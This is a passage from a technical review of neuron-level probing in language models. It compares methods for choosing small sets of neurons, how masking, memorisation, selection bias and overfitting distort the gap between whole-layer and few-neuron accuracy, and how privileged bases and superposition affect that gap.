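where N is the Gaussian density and the subscript *C* means keeping only that set's entries of the mean and its rows and columns of the covariance matrix. One fit on all 768 coordinates therefore supplies a probe for every possible subset. Since each value has its own covariance matrix, the boundary between classes can be curved, so this isn't a linear probe. The greedy search used log-likelihood on separate validation data and ran until it had 50 coordinates.

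Greedy selection never removes a neuron it has already chosen. In the three-neuron example, it selects neuron 3 first, then neuron 1, which brings accuracy to 82%, and adds neuron 2 only at the third step. If two neurons are informative only together, greedy selection may miss both, because adding either one alone doesn't improve accuracy.

The Gaussian assumption can also make the probe miss informative neurons. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show two fastText coordinates that are informative about grammatical number in Portuguese but don't follow a joint bell curve. Their probe didn't favour that pair, and they found it only with a different distribution. A poor fit also gets worse as neurons are added. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) tested the Gaussian probe on random sets of multilingual BERT coordinates for 29 combinations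 of language and grammatical property. They estimated the share of the property's uncertainty that the coordinates remove. The true share can't be negative, but the average estimate was −0.15 for ten coordinates, −1.20 for fifty and about −1,067 for all 768, because the probe became extremely confident in wrong answers. Its accuracy fell much less, and was generally higher than that of the linear probes they compared it with.

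### One probe for every subset

Stańczak and colleagues replaced the Gaussian probe with one linear probe trained to cope with missing neurons. They treat the set *C* as an unknown (a latent variable) and maximise a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the labels,

E_q[log p(label, C | h)] + H(q)

Here *q* is a probability distribution over sets of neurons, E_q is the average over sets drawn from it, and H(q) is its entropy, which is higher when the sets are more varied. At each training step, the procedure draws five sets, zeroes all neurons outside each set, and adjusts the probe's weights and *q*. In the "Poisson" version, each neuron enters a set independently, with its own probability. The "conditional Poisson" version first draws a set size at random, so small sets appear in training as often as large ones. After training, a greedy search uses the probe to pick neurons without further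 training.

This removes the Gaussian assumption but uses the same list of weights for every subset, and the two-neuron formulas imply that the best weight for a neuron depends on which others are present. Stańczak and colleagues measured how much worse the shared weights perform on six properties by training a new probe for each of many random subsets, which took hours instead of minutes.

| Share of uncertainty removed | 10 neurons | 50 | 100 | 500 |
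|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights (conditional Poisson) | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| New probe for each subset | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

A probe with shared weights recovers less than half as much as a newly trained probe from ten neurons, but almost as much from 500. Without a final retraining, the method would therefore exaggerate the difference between few neurons and many. Retraining on the chosen neurons corrects their score, but the search may already have missed better ones.

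### Removing neurons, and exact search

Gurnee and colleagues proposed two further methods for MLP neurons. One, adaptive thresholding, trains an elastic-net probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, and retrains on them, repeating this with smaller and smaller sets. Retraining corrects some of the errors made by ranking the weights only once, because when one of two duplicate neurons is dropped, its weight shifts to the other. But the method can't bring back a neuron it has dropped. In the three-neuron example, it drops neuron 3 first, which is right for *k* = 2 but wrong for *k* = 1.

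Optimal sparse probing tries to solve the NP-hard problem directly. It trains a support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, with at most *k* nonzero weights, using an algorithm that can prove that no other set of *k* neurons fits the training data better. The proof applies only to the candidate neurons the algorithm is given, and only for one particular loss and penalty. To keep the computation manageable, Gurnee and colleagues gave it the 50 neurons with the largest difference in class averages and stopped the search after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached for larger *k*. A neuron that only cancels noise would rarely be among those 50.

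The comparison covered more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models. The table gives each method's average F1 score, using the best layer for each model and property and a new probe trained on the neurons the method chose.

| Method | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of class averages | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
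| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32 |
| Weights of an L1 probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53 |

Ranking by weights is the worst of the informed methods for one neuron and the best for eight, as the three-neuron example suggests. However, the differences are small, and eight neurons chosen by the simplest score come within two points of the best result. This is some evidence that a large gap in these models doesn't come from choosing the wrong one of these methods. It is weaker evidence that the methods come close to the true optimum, because all of them were limited to a shortlist of at most 1,024 neurons per layer, ranked by difference in class averages. The shortlist covers half of a layer's MLP neurons in the smallest model and one in sixteen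 in the largest.

### Testing rankings separately from probes

Researchers have often used the same probe to rank neurons and to score the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov call this a pitfall, because a low score could come from a bad ranking or from a probe that uses informative neurons poorly. To separate these causes, they tested each ranking with probes that had not produced it.

Their main experiment used multilingual BERT, nine languages and 13 grammatical attributes such as tense, gender and case. They probed the 768 residual-stream coordinates at layers 2, 7 and 12, which gave 156 configurations of language, attribute and layer. They ranked the neurons in three ways, by the weights of the linear probe, by the greedy Gaussian method and by Probeless. They also reversed each ranking so that the supposedly worst neurons came first, and added a random order. For each of the seven orderings,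 they gave the first *k* neurons to a linear probe and to a Gaussian probe, with *k* up to 150.

For a given probe, the proper order generally beat the random order, which beat the reversed one, so all three methods find informative neurons. In slightly under half of the configurations, this also held across probes, with every proper ranking beating the random order and the random order beating every reversed ranking, whichever probe used them. In the rest, one probe did better with random or even reversed neurons than the other did with its own best ranking.

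This happened in both directions. In some configurations, the Gaussian probe was more accurate even with badly chosen neurons, once it had enough of them. Antverg and Belinkov attribute this to memorisation, because the Gaussian probe's selectivity was lower than the linear probe's in every configuration beyond a certain *k*. They measured selectivity by giving each word a random label and testing whether the probe could learn it. The Gaussian probe was more accurate in this way in most of the part-of-speech configurations. Pronouns, determiners and similar classes contain a limited set of words, so a probe can do well by memorising words, without detecting grammar.

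In other configurations, the linear probe scored higher despite its badly chosen neurons, because the Gaussian probe failed. The Gaussian probe's accuracy stalled or fell as it received more neurons, sometimes below the score for always guessing the most common answer. In these cases, few or no informative coordinates followed a bell curve. Someone who ran only the Gaussian method would find low *k*-neuron accuracy and might conclude that the property is widely distributed, even though a linear probe could read it from the same coordinates.

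With few neurons, the linear probe was more accurate using the Gaussian ranking than using its own ranking, which became the better of the two only as *k* grew. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that greedy search picks the first few neurons well but then misses good combinations and non-Gaussian neurons. The Probeless ranking usually came third, though it did best in a separate test of which neurons the model uses.

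A low *k*-neuron score has at least three possible explanations: the information is spread across many neurons, the ranking missed the right ones, or the probe couldn't read the property from them. Researchers can check the ranking by trying another with the same probe, and check the probe by trying another on the same neurons. If either change raises the score without lowering selectivity, the original score was too low. The whole-layer score must come from the same kind of probe as the *k*-neuron score, or the gap between them will also include the difference between two classifiers.

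### When rankings disagree

Another way to check a ranking is to see whether other methods choose the same neurons. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) compared six rankings on BERT and two related models in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*. For parts of speech in BERT, the elastic-net ranking shared up to 66% of its top neurons with Probeless and 64% with the lasso. The ridge ranking shared at most 29% with any other ranking. The greedy Gaussian ranking shared very little with the others, though more than a random ranking did.

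They propose this agreement as a measure of quality because they consider probe accuracy unreliable. On BERT's part-of-speech tags, with two equally common classes, a linear probe reached 81% with 30 random neurons and 91–95% with 30 chosen by the rankings they tested this way. The ridge ranking had the highest accuracy despite its low agreement, possibly because a similar linear classifier did the scoring. But for measuring how much can be read from *k* neurons, the most accurate ranking gives the best lower bound, whether or not other methods choose the same neurons. Methods can also agree because they share a weakness, such as missing noise cancellers when they score neurons individually. Low agreement should also be expected when one method avoids near-copies and another collects them. The Gaussian ranking agreed least with the others but supplied the best small sets in Antverg and Belinkov's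 experiment.

On Fan, Dalvi and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, the elastic-net ranking's agreement with the others also fell from 0.54 at BERT's layer 6 to 0.39 at its last layer, while Probeless's agreement barely changed. They think this is because neurons in the last layer are more strongly correlated. If so, a *k*-neuron score based on probe weights could drop near the output partly because the ranking becomes less reliable there.

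Two papers from late 2026 rank neurons by their effect on the model. One of them, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, compares eight scores by testing whether groups of the chosen neurons are necessary and sufficient for a model's predictions. The results favour scores that combine the size of a neuron's activation with the prediction's sensitivity to it. Such a score doesn't require labels for a property, so it measures something different from a probe's ranking, and the neurons that matter most for the output may not be the ones from which a property is easiest to read.

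*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares a causal ranking of this kind with one based on information gain, for single coordinates of attention heads in five models. In three of the models, one coordinate matched or nearly matched the AUC of its whole head, at 0.969 or above, but the two rankings put different coordinates first. The paper attributes this to several coordinates carrying overlapping versions of the same signal. In such a case, the score for *k* = 1 can be close to its maximum even though which neuron ranks as best depends on the method. In another of the five models, the best coordinate from the causal search did no better than a random one, which could mean that no single coordinate suffices or that the search missed one that does.

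## How much of the gap the measuring method produces

The measured gap can be 17 points or zero for much the same set of neurons, depending on whether the researcher retrains the probe after removing the other neurons. Other choices, such as how to split the data and which score to report, can also widen, shrink or reverse the gap.

### Masking neurons or retraining the probe

Durrani and colleagues tried both approaches on four word-labeling tasks. They counted each residual-stream coordinate from BERT's embedding layer and its 12 blocks as a neuron, 9,984 in all, and ranked them by the weights of an elastic-net probe. In the first test, they kept 20% of the neurons (about 2,000), set the others to zero and ran the original probe unchanged. In the second, they trained new probes on increasing numbers of the top-ranked neurons until one came within about half a point of the full probe's accuracy.

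| Accuracy (%) | Part of speech | Semantic tags | Chunking | CCG supertags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,984 neurons | 96.04 | 92.09 | 95.01 | 92.16 |
| Top 20%, others zeroed | 90.16 | 84.32 | 89.01 | 75.13 |
| Random 20%, others zeroed | 28.45 | 64.28 | 75.83 | 71.11 |
| Bottom 20%, others zeroed | 16.86 | 59.02 | 66.82 | 59.13 |
| New probe on top neurons | 95.86 | 92.12 | 94.99 | 92.36 |
| Neurons in the new probe | 400 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

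A CCG supertag describes a word's syntactic role in detail. For supertags, the whole-layer probe is 17 points more accurate than the same probe restricted to 2,000 neurons without retraining, but slightly less accurate than a new probe trained on 1,500 neurons.

Zeroing neurons lowers a probe's accuracy because it shifts the probe's sum relative to the threshold and because the remaining weights were fitted to the full set of neurons. Suppose two neurons each average 9 when a property is absent and 11 when it is present, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A probe that adds them and outputs "present" above 20 is 92% accurate. With the second neuron at zero, the sum stays near 9 or 11, so the probe always outputs "absent" and is right half the time. A new probe on the first neuron would move the threshold to 10 and reach 84%. Fixing the second neuron at its average would also give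 84% here, but it wouldn't adjust the remaining weights. For example, a neuron that cancelled noise in a removed neuron would now only add noise.

Durrani and colleagues interpret the high accuracy of random neurons on supertags as a sign that complex information is distributed redundantly. But all three masked rows underestimate what a new probe could read, and no new probe was trained on the random or bottom sets. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) trained new probes on such sets. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, its probes used MLP neurons from every layer, read at the last token of the prompt, to predict whether the model would answer a question wrongly. When the sets had as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates, the AUC in Mistral was 0.825 for the selected set, 0.829 on average for random sets and 0.507 for the lowest-ranked neurons.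 On TriviaQA, one of two test datasets, selected sets of 4 to 256 neurons beat random ones from the same layers in every model. Selection therefore matters most for small *k*, and a random set of thousands of neurons can do as well as a selected one when it has its own probe.

The 400 neurons are 4% of the network but more than half the width of a single BERT layer, so the result doesn't show that a few neurons can match one layer. The number also depends on the stopping rule. When Durrani and colleagues allowed accuracy to drop by about two points instead of half a point, the set of neurons selected for supertags shrank from 1,500 to 698, and accuracy fell only from 92.36% to 91.73%.

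### Memorisation and other shortcuts

A probe can do well at part-of-speech tagging partly by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily probes do this. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn this control task only by memorising each word's tag.

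A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective.

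Durrani and colleagues applied the same test to BERT. For parts of speech, selectivity was 14.45 with all 9,984 neurons and 31.68 with the selected 400. The implied accuracy on random tags is about 82% with all neurons and 64% with 400. The extra neurons therefore raised accuracy by 17 points on random tags, which the probe has to memorise, and by 0.2 points on real tags. For supertags, selectivity was 7.33 with all neurons and 15.06 with the selected neurons.

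Part of a large probe's advantage over a small one can therefore come from memorisation. But one can't just subtract the 17 points from a gap, because a probe that can memorise words may not rely on memorisation for the real task. A more direct check is to test on words that never appear in training. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) does this by assigning each query word to only one part of the data.

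*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probe accuracy, but control tasks have critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reads properties by prompting the language model itself. Its method reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy comes entirely from the probe. A random tag still depends on the word, so a layer that makes words easy to identify also makes random tags easy to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, which penalises a probe for its complexity as well as its errors.

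Control tasks need more care when the examples are whole texts. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect concepts such as ambition in short passages. When they randomised the training labels, accuracy on the original test set fell to about 50% in every layer of seven models. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between sequences in small models of formal tasks and also found control accuracy at its baseline. These results are evidence against a leak between training and test data, but they don't measure a probe's capacity to memorise, because a probe that had memorised every shuffled training label would also score at chance on new examples. Hewitt and Liang's control does measure that capacity, because the same words recur in the test set.

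*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different shortcut, the position of a hidden state in a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether inserting a state will succeed, and states from early in the reasoning succeed more often. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by detecting position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

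A probe can also use an obvious feature of the input that happens to correlate with the property. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used the activations of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict whether the code it was about to write would pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. The probe's AUC was 0.881, which fell to 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the part of each coordinate that prompt length could linearly predict. A fair comparison of whole-layer and *k*-neuron scores requires the same correction to both, because a whole-layer probe has more opportunity to use such a feature.

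Some whole-layer accuracy doesn't require a trained network. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) probed models of electrical brain recordings alongside copies with random weights. On sleep and emotion tasks, the untrained copies matched or beat the trained versions for half the models. Random weights mix the input across neurons much as a random rotation does, so an untrained network could also show a large gap between whole-layer and few-neuron accuracy. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) subtracts a random layer's score from the trained layer's to isolate the effect of learning in image networks. Researchers could likewise subtract a random layer's accuracy gap from the trained layer's.

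### Neurons and layers that look good by chance

Choosing neurons on the test data makes the gap look too small, because some uninformative neurons score well by chance. On 200 test items with two equally common classes, an uninformative neuron scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The best of 4,096 such neurons, if they are independent, will typically score about 63%, which is 3.6 standard deviations above that average. Combining neurons inflates the score further. If someone takes the ten neurons with the largest differences in class averages on those 200 items and adds them, with signs chosen so that the differences don't cancel, the sum scores about 77% on the same items.

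Choosing the layer on the test data usually widens the gap, because it inflates the whole-layer score. Suppose probes on 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors were independent, the best probe would score about 86% on a 200-item test. In practice, probes on neighbouring layers make many of the same errors. If the errors of every two probes had a correlation of 0.9, the inflation would be only about 2 points.

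The measured inflation from choosing a layer varies widely. In *Character Information in Language Models*, choosing among twelve layers inflated average accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 points, depending on the task. Jeon and colleagues found that inflation averaged 0.034 on their 0-to-1 scores and reached at most 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, choosing the layer properly reversed the sign of the difference between the peak and the output layer. Di Cicco's eight layers had nearly identical cross-validated AUCs, from 0.873 to 0.878, so the choice of layer could make little difference.

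*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) shows how large the effect can be with about a thousand candidates. For each of 1,024 attention heads in Mistral-7B, Robbani correlated the distances between demographic groups in the model's activations with the distances between their real survey answers. To measure what chance could produce, Robbani shuffled the group labels many times and recorded the best correlation over all heads each time. The 95th percentile of these best correlations was about 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type of group. With the real labels, the best heads reached 0.45 to 0.74. When Robbani chose heads on one part of the data and scored them on another, their correlations were 0.21 to 0.63.

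To avoid this bias, a researcher can make every choice inside the training data:

1. Divide the examples into parts, called folds, and set one aside for testing.
2. Use only the other folds to rescale the activations, rank the neurons and choose the layer, *k* and the penalty. These choices need a further split within the training folds.
3. Train the chosen probe on the training folds and score it once on the test fold.
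4. Repeat with each fold as the test fold and average the scores.

The selected neurons or layer may differ from round to round, so the average describes the whole procedure, not any particular neurons or layer. Di Cicco repeated a similar procedure over 50 random splits. The procedure selected layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, and each of the other six layers at least twice, which is a reason not to read much into which layer came out "best".

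Very small datasets need a further check, because a probe with more inputs than training examples can fit perfectly even when there is no signal. *From Behavior to Mechanism* trains probes with 8,192 inputs on 100 examples, so it reruns the entire procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels and compares the real accuracy with the shuffled-label accuracies. Standard formulas can underestimate how much chance results vary, because cross-validation reuses the same labels for training and testing. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested its procedure on pure noise and therefore uses a chance range 1.4 times as wide as the formula for a single test sample implies.

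### When the whole-layer probe overfits

Even with a perfectly clean test set, a whole-layer probe can score far below its potential because it has too many weights to estimate. Suppose neurons have independent noise, and a simple classifier uses the difference in class averages as its weights. If it estimates those averages from *n* examples, half from each class, its expected accuracy is approximately

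A = Φ( D² / (2√(D² + 4d/n)) )

where *d* is the number of neurons and *D* is their true joint separation. The term 4d/n comes from errors in the estimated averages. Take a layer of 4,096 neurons with a *D*² of 4, half of which is in ten neurons that the researcher already knows.

| Training examples | Ten neurons | Whole layer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 75% | 62% | −14 points |
| 40,000 | 76% | 83% | +7 points |
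| Unlimited | 76% | 84% | +8 points |

Every row uses the same network. With 400 examples, the ten neurons seem to carry more information than the layer that contains them.

A stronger penalty on the weights can recover much of the loss, but many studies use a fixed one. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed penalty, equivalent to the default in the widely used scikit-learn library, with one tuned on validation data. Tuning raised whole-layer accuracy at the best layer by an average of 3.1 points across six language models and six datasets. On hate-speech detection with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 75.9%. If the *k*-neuron score was already as high as it could be, the fixed penalty would have made the measured gap 7.6 points too small.

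Abdelwahab and colleagues found a case where a smaller probe did better. They trained probes on principal components of the activations, which are weighted sums of all the neurons. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a probe on 80 components reached 74% accuracy for ambition, while a probe on all 896 neurons reached 69%. In layer 15, the 80-component probe reached 82% and the full probe reached 89%.

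This helps explain a result from Derogar Odolou and colleagues. On TriviaQA, a linear probe on 16 selected MLP neurons beat one on the entire residual stream of the last layer. Both probes used the scikit-learn default penalty, without rescaling the activations. The whole-layer probe's AUC was 0.762 in Mistral and 0.720 in Qwen, but a small neural network with rescaled inputs reached 0.826 and 0.839 on the same vectors, so the layer held much more information than the linear probe used. The 16 neurons could also come from any layer, so their probe could use activity that the whole-layer probe never received.

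### Choosing the score

The size of a gap also depends on the score used to measure it. The table uses the Gaussian model to convert the accuracies from the earlier example (92% for the whole layer and 68% for its ten best neurons) to other scores.

| Score | Whole layer | Ten neurons | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 68% | 43% |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.75 | 52% |
| Information in the probe's yes-or-no answers | 0.60 bits | 0.10 bits | 16% |
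| *D*² | 7.9 | 0.9 | 11% |

A retained share of 52% in one paper and 16% in another may describe the same result, and neither is the one correct figure.

Mutual information takes account of how common each answer is. For the Latin probe that only matched the majority baseline, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues estimated it at roughly zero, and they gave it priority over accuracy in their analysis. It starts from the label's entropy, the uncertainty in bits before anyone looks at the activations, and subtracts the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

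MI = H(V) − H(V | h)

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues estimated the second term as the probe's average −log₂ p, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct label. Dividing the result by H(V) makes properties with different numbers of values easier to compare. But the estimate depends on the probe giving sensible probabilities. A few confident wrong answers can lower it even while accuracy improves, as happened with some of the coordinates they added.

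Two probes with accuracies near 100% can also differ much more in separation than in accuracy. If ten neurons have a joint separation of 4 and the whole layer has one of 8, their accuracies are 97.7% and 99.997%. The gap is 2.3 points, or about five errors in 200 test items, although the ten neurons hold only a quarter of the layer's *D*². A small gap between two very accurate probes is therefore weak evidence that a property is concentrated in a few neurons, and a harder set of examples would show the difference more clearly.

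Wrong labels lower the highest accuracy a probe can score. Abdelwahab and colleagues labelled their passages with a language model, refining its prompt until its labels matched more than 90% of human labels. If one test label in ten were wrong at random, a probe with a true accuracy of 92% would score 83.6%, and one with a true accuracy of 68% would score 64.4%. The gap would shrink from 24 points to 19, but the retained share would still be 43%.

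## Neurons, directions and superposition

The gap between whole-layer and few-neuron accuracy depends on the choice of axes, even when it is measured perfectly. In the earlier calculation, a random rotation of the layer opened a gap of 26 points without changing the whole-layer probe's accuracy. A *k*-neuron score is therefore more informative in a layer whose neurons have some special status than in one whose coordinates are arbitrary.

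### Privileged bases

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis, or set of coordinate axes, privileged when something in the architecture makes those axes different from other directions. The nonlinearity in an MLP does this because it acts on each neuron separately. For example, a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating them by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Rotating MLP neurons therefore changes what the network computes. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that they do.

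The residual stream has no privileged basis by design, because one could rotate it without changing the model's behavior. Elhage and colleagues (2023) tested whether its coordinates are arbitrary in practice, using a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached extreme values on at least some tokens. They also measured kurtosis, or how heavy a distribution's tails are, across the numbers in each activation vector. A randomly oriented vector has a kurtosis of about 3. The model's vectors had a much higher kurtosis, and a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly 3.

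To find the cause, they first tested layer normalisation, which depends slightly on the choice of basis. The extreme values remained when they replaced it with a version that works identically in every rotated basis. They also considered limited numerical precision, but rotating all the weights of the trained model barely changed its loss. They then trained models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the blocks. These models predicted text as well as the original, but the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. The remaining candidate was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinate axes. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the outliers in a model with 12 million parameters and found no privileged basis when plain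 gradient descent replaced Adam.

The coordinates of a normally trained residual stream are therefore not arbitrary, but their alignment seems to be a side effect of training that the model doesn't need. An extreme value does not make a coordinate informative about any particular property, and it can distort a neuron ranking that depends on the scale of the activations.

To check how much alignment with individual neurons matters for a property, one can rotate the activations at random, rank the new coordinates and retrain the *k*-neuron probe. If the score stays the same, the original neurons were no better for reading the property than random coordinates. If it falls, the drop measures how far training has concentrated the property in particular neurons.

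### One direction, many neurons

Much interpretability research assumes that a network represents a feature, such as "the text is in French", by adding a multiple of a fixed direction to the activation vector:

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + …

Here f_i is the value of feature *i* and w_i is its direction. In word vectors, for example, researchers have found a direction that separates male from female words. A whole-layer linear probe can read such a feature with one weighted sum, but a *k*-neuron probe receives only *k* coordinates, which may contain little of w_i.

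A large gap in the residual stream can therefore occur even with the simplest possible encoding, a single number along a single direction. The feature is then correctly called "distributed over neurons", but the phrase describes only the angle between its direction and the coordinate axes. Some properties need more than one direction. Shi and colleagues cite work in which language models represent days of the week and months as circles in two-dimensional planes, although they note that researchers still dispute how to interpret these circles.

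### More features than dimensions

A layer with *d* coordinates has room for *d* directions at right angles. If it represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. A probe that reads the layer along a direction *v* then computes

v·h = (v·w_i) f_i + Σ (v·w_j) f_j

where the sum runs over all features other than *i*. The first term is the signal and the sum is interference. In the Gaussian model used earlier, interference counts as noise, and neurons that take part in representing the same features share some of it. Superposition is thus one reason why a probe may need extra neurons that only cancel noise.

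To see when superposition arises, they trained small networks to compress a list of features *x* into a shorter vector and then recover it:

h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on features assigned more importance. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three when the features were always nonzero. When they were rarely nonzero, it stored more than two, along overlapping directions. Rare features seldom interfere because they are seldom nonzero together, and the ReLU and a negative *b* can remove the little interference that remains.

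Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, which has two features and one dimension. Each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the other, and the network stores h = f_1 − f_2. A value of 1 means only the first feature is present, −1 means only the second is, and 0 could mean neither or both. The best linear estimate of f_1 from h explains only half of the variance in f_1, however rare the features are.

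A logistic-regression probe avoids this limit because it applies a threshold. If it classifies the first feature as present whenever *h* is above 0.5, it is wrong only when both features are present, which happens once in 400 inputs when *p* is 5%. So superposition alone need not lower a whole-layer probe's accuracy much. The limits are more serious when many features are active at once. The number of dimensions must grow almost with the square of *k* for one linear map to recover every possible combination of *k* active features to a fixed accuracy. Methods that search for the few active features behind each activation vector can work with a number of dimensions roughly proportional to *k*.

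These toy networks have no privileged basis, so asking what their individual neurons represent makes little sense. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the compressed layer, as in an MLP. When features were often active, many neurons represented one feature each. As features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, responding to several unrelated features. Some networks contained both kinds. In a related network that used 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature, while weaker ones would have mixed causes.

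Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Rotating features that lie at right angles to each other makes neurons respond to several of them. Shi and colleagues describe another case, incidental polysemanticity, in which random initial weights assign several features to the same neuron and training leaves them there, even though the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They therefore define superposition by the features' directions, which must overlap while still allowing a single decoder to recover every feature to a stated accuracy. These directions are usually unknown in a trained language model, so neither a large accuracy gap nor a set of polysemantic neurons is enough to show that the model uses superposition.

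### Word pairs and context neurons

Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in the Pythia models using word pairs such as "social security" and "prime factors", which mean something different from their separate words. A model receives the two words as separate tokens and has to combine them. There are far more common word pairs than neurons, so the model can't give each pair its own neuron.

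They probed MLP neurons for 21 such pairs. The negative examples contained one of the two words paired with a different word, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting a single word. For every pair, they found many individual neurons that separated the pair from the negative examples almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the "he" of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

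For "social security", they found three neurons in the same layer that all responded to the phrase. Each also responded to other text, sometimes more strongly. But the other phrases that activated one neuron mostly didn't activate the other two, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. This works well for word pairs because only one pair can end at a given token, so two pairs never interfere by being present at the same time.

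The accuracy gap for "social security" therefore depends on the negative examples, even though the network is the same. The gap is close to zero when the negatives are phrases that share one of the two words, because a single neuron does almost as well as any larger set. When the negatives are all kinds of text, a single neuron gives many false alarms, while the three-neuron sum gives very few.

Gurnee and colleagues also found indirect evidence that superposition is most common in early layers. In an idealised model of how neurons could store many word sequences in superposition, the neurons have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which keep them inactive unless several inputs together activate them. In the Pythia models, roughly the first quarter of the MLPs showed this pattern much more than the rest.

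At the other extreme, they found neurons that are informative alone. They expected a model to reserve whole neurons for the context of a passage, such as its language, because context affects the prediction of almost every token and several context features can be present at once. They averaged activations over each passage and probed for the languages of European Parliament proceedings, the programming languages of source files and the source of each document. They then checked the best neurons token by token. One is active on French text, another on US patent documents. A third, in the 1-billion-parameter model, is active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. (Removing such a neuron mainly harms the model's predictions in the matching context.)

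Even these neurons don't match their labels exactly. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, and many of the code neurons are inactive in code comments. Another neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to affect the score. A single-neuron probe can therefore score very high even when the neuron represents something broader than the labeled property.

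### Union, conjunction or superposition

Superposition can cause one neuron to predict a property poorly while several together predict it well, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that two other arrangements give the same result.

The property may be a union of narrower features. Researchers have found neurons that respond to the names of athletes in particular sports, and a probe for "athlete" could combine these. Suppose that athletes divide equally among five sports, with one perfect neuron for each, and that half of the test examples are athletes. A probe on one neuron detects a fifth of the athletes and classifies 60% of the examples correctly. A probe on all five neurons classifies every example correctly.

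The property may instead be a conjunction of broader features. A model could represent "living female footballer" with separate neurons for living people, women and footballers. Suppose each feature applies to half of a population, independently of the others, and the test compares living female footballers with an equal number of other people chosen at random. Any one of these neurons then classifies 79% of the examples correctly, and all three together classify 100%. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive.

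Checking which neurons are active on the same examples (their co-activation) can distinguish a union from superposition. In a union, usually only one neuron is active for each athlete. In superposition, as with "social security", all the neurons are active whenever the property is present. This is also true of a conjunction, so co-activation can't distinguish a conjunction from superposition. The table shows the ideal form of each arrangement. Recall is the share of positive examples that a neuron detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct.

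| Arrangement | Recall of one neuron | Precision of one neuron | Neurons active on a positive example |
|---|---|---|---|
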